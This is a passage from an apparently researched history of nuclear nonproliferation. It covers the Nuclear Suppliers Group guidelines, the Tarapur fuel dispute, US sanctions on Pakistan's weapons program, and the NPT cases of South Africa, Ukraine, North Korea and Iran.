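The few countries that could export reactors, fuel or heavy water could set new conditions on their sales without India's consent. The conditions would also apply to future buyers, who by then worried American officials more than India did. West Germany was negotiating a large sale to Brazil with safeguards that Washington thought too loose, and France was signing contracts, probably including some with Pakistan and South Korea.

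A Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, had already founded a committee of exporters to work out which goods Article III(2) of the NPT covered. It kept a "trigger list" of items that a supplier could export only under safeguards, but the list left out technology such as designs and know-how. France, a major exporter that had refused to sign the NPT, stayed away because the committee was tied to the treaty. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a study of the British archives, quotes the American official Charles Van Doren giving the British this explanation. To include France, Washington needed a new group with no formal link to the NPT.

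### Seven suppliers and a promise to France

Kissinger approved the idea in August 1974, though he did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote". He chose a small, quiet meeting of the most advanced suppliers over a large public conference. The Americans invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. France's attendance mattered most, because the Germans and Japanese were unlikely to come without it.

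French officials feared being outvoted and looking like members of a cartel. National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes Kissinger's exchange with the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues. Kissinger promised him in writing that the suppliers would decide by consensus, their decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and the meetings would stay confidential. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), still decides by consensus. This rule gives every member a veto over nuclear trade policy, and it began as a concession to France, which had rejected the NPT.

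The seven met in London in April 1975. They soon agreed that exports should carry safeguards, but disagreed over how much the safeguards should cover. Canada wanted a buyer to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all its nuclear material, before it could import anything on the list. France was willing to require safeguards only on the goods it sold, and called the Canadian plan "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". That description was fair, because a country that accepted Canada's terms to buy a reactor would have taken on most of what Article III requires without signing the NPT.

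British officials counted four of the seven in favor of the Canadian plan and thought two more would follow if France did. Kissinger would not isolate the French, even though the US government's first proposals had contained the substance of full-scope safeguards. In November 1975 the group agreed on guidelines that did not require such safeguards.

At the same meeting the members discussed whether to admit "customer" countries, which could in time have included India and Pakistan, but did not decide. The group grew to 15, all from Europe, North America and Japan. After President Carter took office in 1977, American diplomats switched to pressing for full-scope safeguards, and France and West Germany refused. The group held a full meeting that September and did not hold another until March 1991.

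### The guidelines of 1978

In January 1978 the 15 governments sent the guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February as INFCIRC/254. They are parallel national policies, with no force in international law. IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) contains the full text, which applies to sales to "any non-nuclear-weapon State". The main provisions are these:

- A buyer's government must formally exclude any use that would result in a nuclear explosive device.
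- The IAEA must safeguard whatever the supplier sends from the trigger list. The list includes reactors, enrichment and reprocessing equipment, and bulk shipments of uranium or heavy water.
- If a supplier sells a plant or technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, safeguards must also cover plants of the same type that the buyer builds later. For at least 20 years, suppliers presume that any such plant is a copy.
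- Suppliers should exercise restraint in selling those technologies at all.
- If a buyer explodes a device or breaks its safeguards, the suppliers consult and agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear trade with it.
- Any change to the guidelines requires unanimous consent.

If these terms had applied in the 1950s, inspectors would have monitored CIRUS, and India could not have argued that its contracts allowed a peaceful explosion. The guidelines did much less to control what a country built for itself. Their rule on copies omitted reactors, so a buyer could learn from an imported reactor and build another that no inspector would see. George Vest, the American official who ran the negotiations, had told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development.

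Several members said on record that they thought the text too weak. Czechoslovakia and Poland attached letters saying they would supply only countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union promised to keep seeking agreement on that principle.

### An old contract meets a new law: Tarapur

In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 10 March 1978, the US Congress barred nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that lacked full-scope safeguards, without waiting for the other suppliers to do the same. The act also required the United States to stop exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device.

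The first serious test of the law concerned two power reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. American firms had built them, and they ran on American low-enriched uranium under a 1963 agreement. The reactors were already under safeguards, but the new law made fuel shipments depend on safeguards at India's other nuclear facilities as well, which the 1963 agreement had not required.

Congress delayed the condition. According to the text on GovInfo, it applied to export applications filed more than 18 months after the law was passed (September 1979), or to those whose first shipment would come at least 24 months after passage (March 1980). Carter hoped to persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards in the meantime. In April 1978 he overruled the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses American nuclear exports, and sent India about eight tonnes of fuel.

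India refused the safeguards but kept ordering fuel, applying for 19.8 tonnes in September 1978 and a similar amount in August 1979. Both applications met the first deadline, but the administration held them up while it negotiated, and the second deadline passed before any of the fuel had left. The State Department then argued that the new condition did not apply to these orders. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed. According to a commission document, Joseph Nye, the official in charge of the policy in 1978, had told Congress that a buyer must have safeguards on everything "within two years". Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the commissioners had voted unanimously against the licenses.

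Carter overruled them again. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he notified Congress on 19 June that he was authorizing the export of 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, and Iran was holding American hostages. A State Department official told reporters that a major factor was the wish for closer ties with India in view of those conflicts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980). Secretary of State Edmund Muskie said the sale would also preserve some influence over India's nuclear policy.

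Congress could stop the shipment only if both houses voted against it. The House did so by 299 to 98 (League of Conservation Voters, *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India*, 1980). Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, and on 24 September the Senate allowed the sale by 48 votes to 46.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* reports that all American nuclear exports to India ceased under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. France took over the supply of fuel to the Tarapur plant on the terms of the American agreement. China followed in the 1990s, and Russia supplied the plant from 2001 to 2004.

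Each side had a reasonable complaint. The United States was asking India to accept inspection across its program in return for fuel that an existing agreement provided for. Jonathan Bingham, who led the opposition in the House, answered that India had already used earlier American supplies for a nuclear explosion and was building plants outside safeguards. He also thought Carter was defying the clear intent of the law. The cut-off did not settle this argument or bring India to accept full-scope safeguards. The United States lost its place as Tarapur's supplier, along with the influence Muskie had hoped to keep.

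### Full-scope safeguards become the common rule

The suppliers met again in 1991, after the Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons program. On 3 April 1992 in Warsaw, 27 governments adopted the condition that France had blocked in 1975. Under the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), a supplier should not authorize trigger-list exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has a full-scope safeguards agreement in force.

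France had removed the obstacle by deciding in 1991 to join the NPT, which it did in August 1992. Every member of the group was then a party to the treaty, so none stood to lose trade with the others. Several had already adopted the condition on their own. A British record of October 1991, summarized in Nonproarchive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), lists France among them, although the Congressional Research Service dates France's decision to adopt the condition to 1995.

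Iraq explains the timing of the Warsaw condition better than the condition itself. As an NPT party with full-scope safeguards, Iraq would have met the condition, which mainly affected the few states still outside the treaty. At the same meeting, the group responded to the Iraqi problem more directly by agreeing to control "dual-use" goods, meaning equipment with both ordinary industrial and nuclear uses.

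The drafters avoided a repeat of Tarapur by exempting existing agreements and contracts, though their statement urges members to bring those into line. It also allows a sale without full-scope safeguards in exceptional cases, when a supplier considers the sale essential for the safe operation of an existing plant. These clauses made the rule easier to accept but also harder to enforce. Stewart found that by 1994 there was concern within the group that Russia was not keeping its commitment, because it was supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant.

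For India the condition came close to a demand that it join the NPT, since safeguards on all its nuclear activities would have left no room for a weapons program. The rule treated a government that guarded its material well and never helped another country toward a bomb the same as one that guarded its material poorly and did help others. A country could be exempted only if the suppliers agreed unanimously, as they did for India in 2008.

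### What the cut-off cost India

India's nuclear power program stayed small. Around 2005, three decades after the test, nuclear plants made up 2.7 percent of the country's installed electrical capacity, according to a figure the Congressional Research Service takes from Henry Sokolski, a critic of nuclear trade with India. Export controls were one cause, but it is hard to say how much they mattered, because nuclear power is expensive and Indian planners had also missed targets for other reasons.

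The controls had a clearer effect on the kind of reactor India built. Indian engineers finished the second Canadian-designed power reactor in Rajasthan themselves, then built a series of the same type. These reactors run on natural uranium, so India could fuel them without a foreign enrichment plant, although it depended on its own limited mines. It also had to make its own heavy water and reactor components. By the time the suppliers adopted the Warsaw rule, India's nuclear industry could operate without their exports, though at a small scale and a high cost.

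Little evidence suggests that the export rules slowed India's weapons program. On the day of the 1974 test, the State Department's intelligence bureau forecast that two large reactors then under construction, both outside safeguards, could eventually yield plutonium for 50 to 70 bombs. The export conditions gave suppliers no leverage over those reactors or over CIRUS, which kept running. A weapons program also needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations, so a shortage affected electricity generation first. Because only imported reactors came with inspections, the push toward self-reliance enlarged the uninspected part of India's nuclear program.

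India did not test again for 24 years. The penalties may well have contributed by making Indian leaders fear losing more trade and aid. But the leaders also had their own doubts about building an arsenal, and the effect of those doubts is difficult to separate from that of foreign pressure.

The rules probably restrained other countries more than India, which already had a reactor, a plant to separate plutonium and the people to run both when the suppliers first met in London. Asterisk recounts that after India's test, the CIA thought ten more nations had the potential and the incentive to build a bomb. By Asterisk's count, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since. Security guarantees from the superpowers and the growth of the NPT explain part of that record. Export controls helped most where a government still needed to buy a complete plant. France, for example, cancelled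 the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, which turned to enrichment and bought the parts separately.

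## Pakistan's program and American sanctions, 1976 to 1990

In 1972, more than two years before India's nuclear test, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided that Pakistan would build nuclear weapons. He made the decision after Pakistan lost a war with India and, with it, the territory that became Bangladesh. Pakistan had stayed out of the NPT, but it depended on American aid, and Congress passed laws to cut off that aid if the program went ahead. American presidents found ways around those laws for most of the 1980s.

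### A French plant and stolen plans

In 1973 Bhutto's government began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant, and American officials concentrated on stopping the sale. *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a National Security Archive collection of declassified papers, includes a December 1975 estimate that Pakistan could have a plutonium weapon as early as 1978. In 1978 France offered to change the plant so that its product would be useless for weapons. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto the year before, refused, and French officials concluded that Pakistan wanted the bomb. Pakistan announced on 23 August 1978 that the deal was off.

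By then Pakistan was well on the way to another source of bomb material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had stolen uranium enrichment plans in the Netherlands from URENCO, a European enrichment company. Khan and his associates bought the equipment piece by piece, mostly in Europe. Much of it was dual-use, so purchases could pass as ordinary industrial orders. British customs officials noticed the pattern in 1978, but Britain acted too late to stop the sale of one important type of equipment, which the Pakistanis soon learned to make themselves.

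American intelligence had assumed that Pakistan would use plutonium. In April 1978 the CIA wrote that even a very crude Pakistani device was probably many years away. Nine months later its analysts thought that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology for enriching uranium, and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" the program.

### How the three amendments worked

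Congress had already begun to attach conditions to foreign aid. *Confrontation and Retreat* (Hathaway 2000) dates the three main amendments, each named after its Senate sponsor, to 1976, 1977 and 1985. Congress rewrote the first two in 1994, and the table uses the rewritten versions where the details matter.

| Amendment | Trigger | What stopped | How aid could continue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
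| Symington, 1976 | A country supplied or received enrichment technology without full-scope safeguards in the receiving country | Economic and military aid, military training, credits and guarantees | The president certified that a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests, and that the country had given reliable assurances that it would not develop nuclear weapons or help others to do so |
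| Glenn, 1977, on reprocessing | A country supplied or received reprocessing technology, even under safeguards | The same | The president certified that a cut-off would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or endanger common defense and security |
| Glenn, 1977, on explosions | A non-nuclear-weapon state exploded a nuclear device | Foreign aid; from 1994 also arms sales, government credit and American bank loans to its government | The president could delay once, for 30 days of a congressional session; a waiver needed a vote of Congress |
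| Pressler, 1985 | The president had not certified that year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device and that aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one | Most economic and military aid to Pakistan | The amendment had no waiver |

The rule on explosions relied on the NPT's cutoff date, because the United States Code's *Nuclear reprocessing transfers, illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices* (2010) uses the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. President Clinton applied this rule to India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests.

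The Symington provision in the United States Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* covers only transfers since 4 August 1977, and the reprocessing rule has the same starting date. That date excludes the French help Israel received at Dimona and India's 1974 explosion, but Pakistan was still buying after it.

If the president did nothing, aid continued under the Symington and Glenn amendments but stopped for Pakistan under the Pressler amendment, which required him to sign a certificate each year. Symington and Glenn cut off aid only after the president determined that a country had met the conditions for a cutoff.

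### The cut-off of 1979

President Carter's officials first stopped development aid to Pakistan in September 1977, over the French reprocessing plant, without announcing it. In October 1978 they told Pakistan that aid could resume. Within months they had evidence of Pakistan's enrichment program, which the Symington Amendment covered.

The administration was reluctant to use the law because the Shah of Iran was losing power and communists had taken over Afghanistan, which made Pakistan look more valuable as a friend. In January 1979 a White House committee decided not to invoke the amendment, but by March the evidence was too strong to ignore, and the State Department's legal adviser found a clear violation. On 6 April the administration announced that it was cutting off aid. It applied the law narrowly, making no new aid commitments but still paying out money it had already committed.

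Pakistan's foreign minister, Agha Shahi, complained of a double standard, since Washington had never pushed India as hard. He had a point, because India had exploded a device and Washington was still sending it reactor fuel. Shahi said Pakistan would accept a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, a joint declaration or mutual inspections with India. It is hard to tell how sincere the offer was, because India's prime minister, Morarji Desai, would not negotiate a joint agreement. Desai said his pledge not to build weapons was enough, and that if Pakistan were about to test a bomb he would act at once "to smash it".

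Two American assistant secretaries of state proposed offering Pakistan $290 million in military and economic aid to stop its nuclear program, but their colleagues rejected the idea, partly because Congress would never approve it. The ambassador, Arthur Hummel, thought only a security guarantee against India could work. An interagency group reviewed all the options in March and judged that none was likely to succeed.

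Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nonproliferation, argued against accepting a Pakistani bomb even if Pakistan did not test it. He warned Carter in June that the United States could already be accused of acquiescing in Israel's program. He wrote that a second exception would "drain most of the consistency" out of Carter's policy. Carter noted that he agreed.

### Aid returns with the war in Afghanistan

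The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Pakistan became the American supply route to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". President Reagan offered much more. Senator Larry Pressler wrote in *Pakistan and the F-16's* (1995) that Pakistan received about $5 billion in American economic and military aid over the decade.

Reagan first needed a way to give Pakistan aid despite the Symington Amendment. The amendment's ordinary waiver required reliable assurances that Pakistan would not develop nuclear weapons, and a claim to have them would have been hard to defend. On 29 December 1981 Congress created a waiver for Pakistan alone. The notes in the United States Code's *Assistance to Pakistan* (2011) show that the president had only to find that aid was in the national interest. The waiver was due to expire in September 1987,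 but Congress kept extending it.

Reagan's officials argued that aid would also slow the nuclear program. Under Secretary of State James Buckley told Congress in 1981 that a stronger and more secure Pakistan would have less reason to want a bomb. State Department officials had said much the same about Israel in 1969.

The United States also tried warnings. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia in July 1982 about secret nuclear purchases. In 1982 and 1984 Reagan set "red lines" against reprocessing, assembling a device, testing, passing on sensitive technology and enriching uranium above 5 percent. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) shows that officials were already debating whether to enforce them.

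### Five certificates

The Pressler amendment was a compromise. Its sponsor later said that Congress might have ended aid to Pakistan in 1985 without it. The amendment was also easier to satisfy than Reagan's red lines, because Pakistan could enrich uranium to weapons grade and still qualify for aid if the president was willing to certify that it had no nuclear device.

Reagan signed the certificate every year from 1985 to 1988, and President George H. W. Bush signed it in 1989. The evidence against Pakistan grew over the same years. In November 1986, a week after Reagan had certified that Pakistan had no weapon, the newspaper report *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near* described intelligence of dramatic progress toward one. In August 1987 Michael Armacost, an under secretary of state, told Zia that Pakistan had enriched uranium above 90 percent despite its promise to stay below 5 percent.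 Zia laughed and replied that the American government would have to accept his word.

A month earlier, American customs agents had arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who was trying to buy special steel and beryllium for the program. A newer law, the Solarz amendment of 1985, cut off aid to any country that illegally sought American goods for a nuclear explosive. Kenneth Adelman, who headed the arms control agency, wanted Reagan to apply it. The State Department feared that doing so would weaken Reagan's hand in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan. The National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013) traces how the dispute ended:

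- On 17 December 1987 a jury convicted Pervez of conspiracy and export offenses. On the same day, Reagan certified that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device.
- On 15 January 1988 Reagan found that the Solarz amendment applied to Pakistan and waived it on security grounds.

Representative James Leach had predicted this at a hearing in July 1987, when he said the amendment put the administration in such a difficult position that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". When a law allows only a complete cut-off or a complete waiver, an important ally is likely to get the waiver. Leach suggested a partial cut instead.

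A month after certifying that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive, Reagan officially found that it was buying material to make one. The two statements are compatible only if "possess" has a narrow meaning. Pakistan maintained that it did not possess a bomb because it had not assembled one. Pressler answered that a country could then own hundreds of weapons by leaving the last screw loose on each. Both governments could use the ambiguity of "possess," as Nixon and Golda Meir had used the ambiguity of "introduce."

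Historians disagree about when the certificates became untrue. Most treat Pakistan as a covert nuclear power from 1990, but Fair argues in *Pakistan's Nuclear Program* that it was one much earlier, perhaps from 1979. Pressler cites press reports of a 1987 West German memorandum, in which a British official was convinced that Pakistan already had "a few small" weapons.

### October 1990

Soviet troops finished leaving Afghanistan in February 1989. Bush nevertheless certified Pakistan that October, and on 28 March 1990 he waived the Symington amendment for another year in his *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(d) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (1990). When the new American fiscal year began on 1 October 1990, he did not renew the certification required by the Pressler amendment, and aid stopped. The Symington waiver was still in force, but it did not cover that requirement.

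The usual explanation, that Washington no longer needed Pakistan, is probably most of the reason, but the evidence had also changed. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said in 1991 that Pakistan had machined six warheads the previous July. Bush had also issued his October 1989 certificate eight months after the Soviet withdrawal, which suggests that the end of the Soviet war was not enough by itself.

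The cut-off left Pakistan without 28 F-16 fighters it had ordered. It had paid about $650 million for 17 of them, and American military financing covered the other 11. Pakistan was still waiting for the aircraft or its money in 1995, when Pressler proposed selling the fighters to Taiwan and the Philippines. Its contracts also made it liable for the cost of storing undelivered equipment, until Congress in 1996 allowed the president to cancel the charge.

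Sanctions had some effect on the program. A British diplomatic file, *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), records a meeting in Islamabad at which an American official named Bartholomew discussed three conditions for restoring aid. Pakistani officials said they had met the first two by stopping production of highly enriched uranium and its conversion into metal. The third was to destroy their existing bomb cores, which they said domestic politics made impossible. Pressler credited sanctions with halting production, which he said $5 billion of aid had failed to do. But by the time Pakistan stopped, it had material for several weapons, and it kept that material.

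### Do sanctions work before a program starts?

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, argues that American sanctions have rarely stopped a weapons program already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. He thinks that cases like Pakistan's, where sanctions seem to have failed, therefore give the wrong impression of how well sanctions work overall.

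The argument depends on a selection effect. Leaders consider the risk of sanctions before they start a weapons program. Once the threat is credible, those whose countries rely heavily on American trade, aid or protection don't start, because they have the most to lose. The leaders who go ahead are the ones who think they can withstand sanctions, so the sanctions the United States ends up imposing mostly fail, even if the threat works well. Miller argues that the threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress had written it into law and presidents had begun to carry it out.

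Miller tested this theory with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions. He added case studies of South Korea and Taiwan, which both began weapons programs while relying on American protection and gave them up under American pressure. He concluded that the evidence supported the theory. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) extends the theory to civil nuclear power, which makes a country easier to monitor and gives it more to lose.

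Pakistan fits the part of the theory about programs already under way, since Bhutto made his decision four years before the Symington amendment. It fits the part about credibility less well, because any government watching in the 1980s could see that a country useful enough to Washington might build most of a bomb and still receive billions of dollars. If few others copied Pakistan, one reason may be that few had a comparable war next door.

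The deterrent effect of sanctions is also hard to prove because the evidence consists of programs that never began. The NPT gained members and suppliers tightened their rules in the same years, which may also have discouraged new programs. Miller's measure of dependence on the United States helps to separate these causes, but imperfectly, because the most dependent states include allies that the United States had promised to defend, and these allies had less need of a bomb.

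Reviewers of Miller's later book on the subject were mostly persuaded. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald called the emphasis on sanctions convincing and well supported. Another contribution to the roundtable questioned whether Congress could keep up its role now that Republicans and Democrats disagree about arms control. President Trump's withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran showed how easily one president can abandon another's commitment, and a government that doubts sanctions will end has little reason to give up its program. Miller (2019) recommended making sanctions relief prompt and substantial, and lifting some sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons where that would help secure a deal.

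### What Khan sold

Khan's network later sold nuclear technology as well as buying it. In 2004 Khan admitted to selling secrets to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He later retracted the confession, and in 2009 the authorities freed him from house arrest, as DefenceTalk reported. How much Pakistan's governments knew or approved is still disputed. CIA analysts had speculated in July 1979 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Saudi Arabia, Libya or Iraq. All three of Khan's customers had promised under the NPT not to seek nuclear weapons. Pakistan had made no promise under the treaty about its exports and did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The ordinary Symington waiver would have required Pakistan's assurance that it would not help other countries get the bomb, but the special waiver of 1981 did not.

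## States that joined or left the treaty, from 1991

Israel, India and Pakistan stayed outside the NPT, but other states joined or left it from 1991. China and France joined as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested nuclear weapons before 1967. South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had nuclear weapons on their territory, gave them up and joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. North Korea, which had joined as a non-nuclear-weapon state, announced that it was leaving and later tested a nuclear weapon. No state has moved from non-nuclear-weapon to nuclear-weapon status under the treaty.

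### China and France join late

China joined the treaty in March 1992 and France in August. Chinese officials had long denounced it as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly, and France had said only that it would behave as if it had signed. Each needed only to deposit its papers with one of the treaty's depositary governments, without negotiating its status or winning a vote.

Both countries kept their arsenals and went on testing until 1996, which the NPT does not forbid. They gave up the freedom to transfer nuclear weapons and to export nuclear goods without safeguards. This was a real change for China, because American intelligence believed that China had given Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s. That history did not affect China's admission, yet India, with a much cleaner export record, could not join on the same terms.

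### South Africa opens its books

South Africa built six bombs while its government was isolated over apartheid and feared Soviet and Cuban forces in Angola. By 1990 the Cubans were leaving and President F.W. de Klerk was preparing to negotiate with the African National Congress. He ordered the six bombs dismantled, along with a seventh that was unfinished. Workers melted down the uranium cores, and officials destroyed the design papers. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 without disclosing that it had built and dismantled the weapons.

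The treaty requires a new member to declare the nuclear material it has, but it did not clearly require South Africa to disclose what it had once done with that material. The IAEA nevertheless set out to check that the declaration was complete, and inspectors began work that November. They mainly wanted to determine how much highly enriched uranium the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, had ever made.

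Inspectors can estimate this from the plant's past operation. Natural uranium contains a known proportion of uranium-235, all of which must end up in the enriched product, the leftover depleted uranium, or waste and losses. If the records show more uranium-235 going in than the declared stocks can account for, the operator may have hidden some of the product. The first calculation for Valindaba showed an apparent gap, and inspectors went through years of operating records with the plant's staff to explain it.

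On 24 March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs. The IAEA then added weapons specialists to its team, who visited the former weapons buildings, interviewed staff and traced the uranium from the enrichment plant into the weapons and back into storage. They also watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. That year the agency reported that the declared uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and that it had found no sign that any part of the weapons program survived.

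A calculation like this never balances exactly, so the inspectors could not prove that nothing was missing. Their confidence rested largely on South Africa's cooperation, including access to places its safeguards agreement did not cover. South Africa retained its highly enriched uranium, under safeguards. By 1995 it had regained its seat on the IAEA's board and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

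### What Ukraine was promised

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were in Ukraine, about 1,400 in Kazakhstan and 81 in Belarus. Ukraine's share was larger than the arsenals of Britain, France and China combined. Moscow kept the launch codes, so the three new states held weapons they could not readily use.

It was unclear at first whether Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan counted as nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. The Soviet Union had exploded a bomb before 1967 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and for a time in 1992 the Kazakh president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, suggested that this made his country a nuclear-weapon state. The United States and Russia wanted only one nuclear successor to the Soviet Union. In the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, the other three countries agreed to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible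 time", and Russia took over the Soviet Union's place as a nuclear-weapon state.

Belarus joined in 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine bargained for longer. Its parliament claimed ownership of the weapons and wanted compensation and security guarantees. In January 1994 Russia agreed to supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States promised money to dismantle missiles and silos.

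The security promises came in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States undertook to:

- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders
- refrain from the threat or use of force against it, and from economic coercion
- not use nuclear weapons against it, except if it attacked them or their allies alongside a nuclear-weapon state
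- seek immediate Security Council action if Ukraine became a victim of aggression, or of a threat of aggression, in which nuclear weapons were used
- consult if questions arose about these commitments

Belarus and Kazakhstan received similar memoranda the same day. The English text of Ukraine's memorandum uses the word "assurances" because American negotiators would not give Ukraine the kind of guarantee NATO members have. It does not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

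Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. In March 2014 Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the memorandum, and Russia declined to take part. President Putin suggested that the change of government in Kyiv had produced a new state, to which Russia had promised nothing. The argument is weak, since a state's treaties normally remain in force after a revolution, but the memorandum provides no court to rule on it and no penalty for a breach.

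It is uncertain whether Ukraine could have kept a usable arsenal. It had missile factories, but it was poor and under pressure from every nuclear-weapon state, and it would have had to replace Moscow's controls and maintain warheads it had not designed. For a government weighing a similar offer now, it matters more that Russia, one of the three powers that signed the promise, later attacked Ukraine.

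### North Korea's two notices

North Korea signed the NPT in 1985, reluctantly, because Moscow had made membership a condition of nuclear assistance. It then took more than five years to conclude the safeguards agreement that members must conclude within 18 months (Du Preez and Potter 2003, *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT*). Inspectors arrived in 1992 and, much as they were doing with South Africa's uranium, checked North Korea's account of its plutonium against their own measurements. North Korea's account did not match. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon. North Korea refused and the next month gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

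Article X lets a party withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, with a statement of the events. Bunn and Rhinelander write in *NPT Withdrawal* that the delay was meant to let the Council deal with any withdrawal that might threaten peace. The treaty gives the Council no power to refuse a withdrawal.

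The extraordinary events North Korea cited were a military exercise that it found threatening and a lack of objectivity among IAEA inspectors (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, says that most if not all of the UN Security Council's permanent members apparently thought these reasons inadequate. But Article X leaves the decision to the withdrawing state, and the treaty has no procedure for ruling on whether its reasons are adequate.

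North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, and began talks with Washington. In the Agreed Framework of 1994, it agreed to freeze its plutonium production and stay in the treaty in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already given all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993.

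Governments and lawyers have since counted in different ways:

- On North Korea's count, it left on 11 January 2003. The research institute SIPRI describes the 2003 announcement in similar terms, as the end of a "moratorium" on the withdrawal of 1993.
- If the January announcement was a new notice, North Korea left on 10 April 2003. Du Preez and Potter call this the generally held view at the time.
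- If it never gave proper notice, it is still a party. Japan took this position when the three months ran out, according to VOA.

North Korea's own count is the hardest to defend. Article X does not mention suspending a notice, and under the general law of treaties a state may revoke one before it takes effect, after which a new withdrawal should need a new notice. Otherwise a state could give notice once, suspend it a day before it took effect, and then be able to leave on a day's notice for as long as it liked. The choice between the other two is closer. That choice affects whether North Korea's later tests broke Article II, but not whether it had broken its safeguards agreement while it was clearly a member.

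The treaty's members have avoided deciding whether North Korea has left. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that nobody had to decide whether to put it on a desk. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) notes that some United Nations documents still describe the country's status as uncertain.

Proper notice from North Korea would probably have made little difference in 2003. The Security Council had three months, counting from January, and met to discuss the withdrawal on 9 April, the day before that period ended. China had blocked a critical statement on 8 April, and the United States did not press for action. The Council's members expressed concern and agreed to follow developments.

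### What Resolution 1718 settled

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1718 (2006)*, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty. The Council also recalled that North Korea "cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon State" under the NPT.

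The Council's wording fits either view of whether North Korea's withdrawal took effect. The Council asked North Korea to "return" to the treaty, which implies that it had left, but also to retract its "announcement" of withdrawal, which suggests that it might not have. The Council avoided having to settle the question by ordering North Korea to give up its weapons and to act strictly in accordance with the obligations of NPT parties. Those orders bind North Korea under the United Nations Charter even if the NPT no longer does.

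North Korea did not comply. It carried out five more nuclear tests by 2017, while the Council extended the sanctions to most of its exports. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, sees no sign that North Korea wants to slow the development of its delivery systems.

### Iran threatens to leave but stays

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and was still a party in late November 2026. On 23 November its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the government had not decided to withdraw (Sputnik's Chinese service, *Iran Is Still a Party to the NPT and Has Not Decided to Withdraw*, 2026). The same day the head of the parliament's national security committee said members could pass a withdrawal law quickly once the leadership decided, according to the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026).

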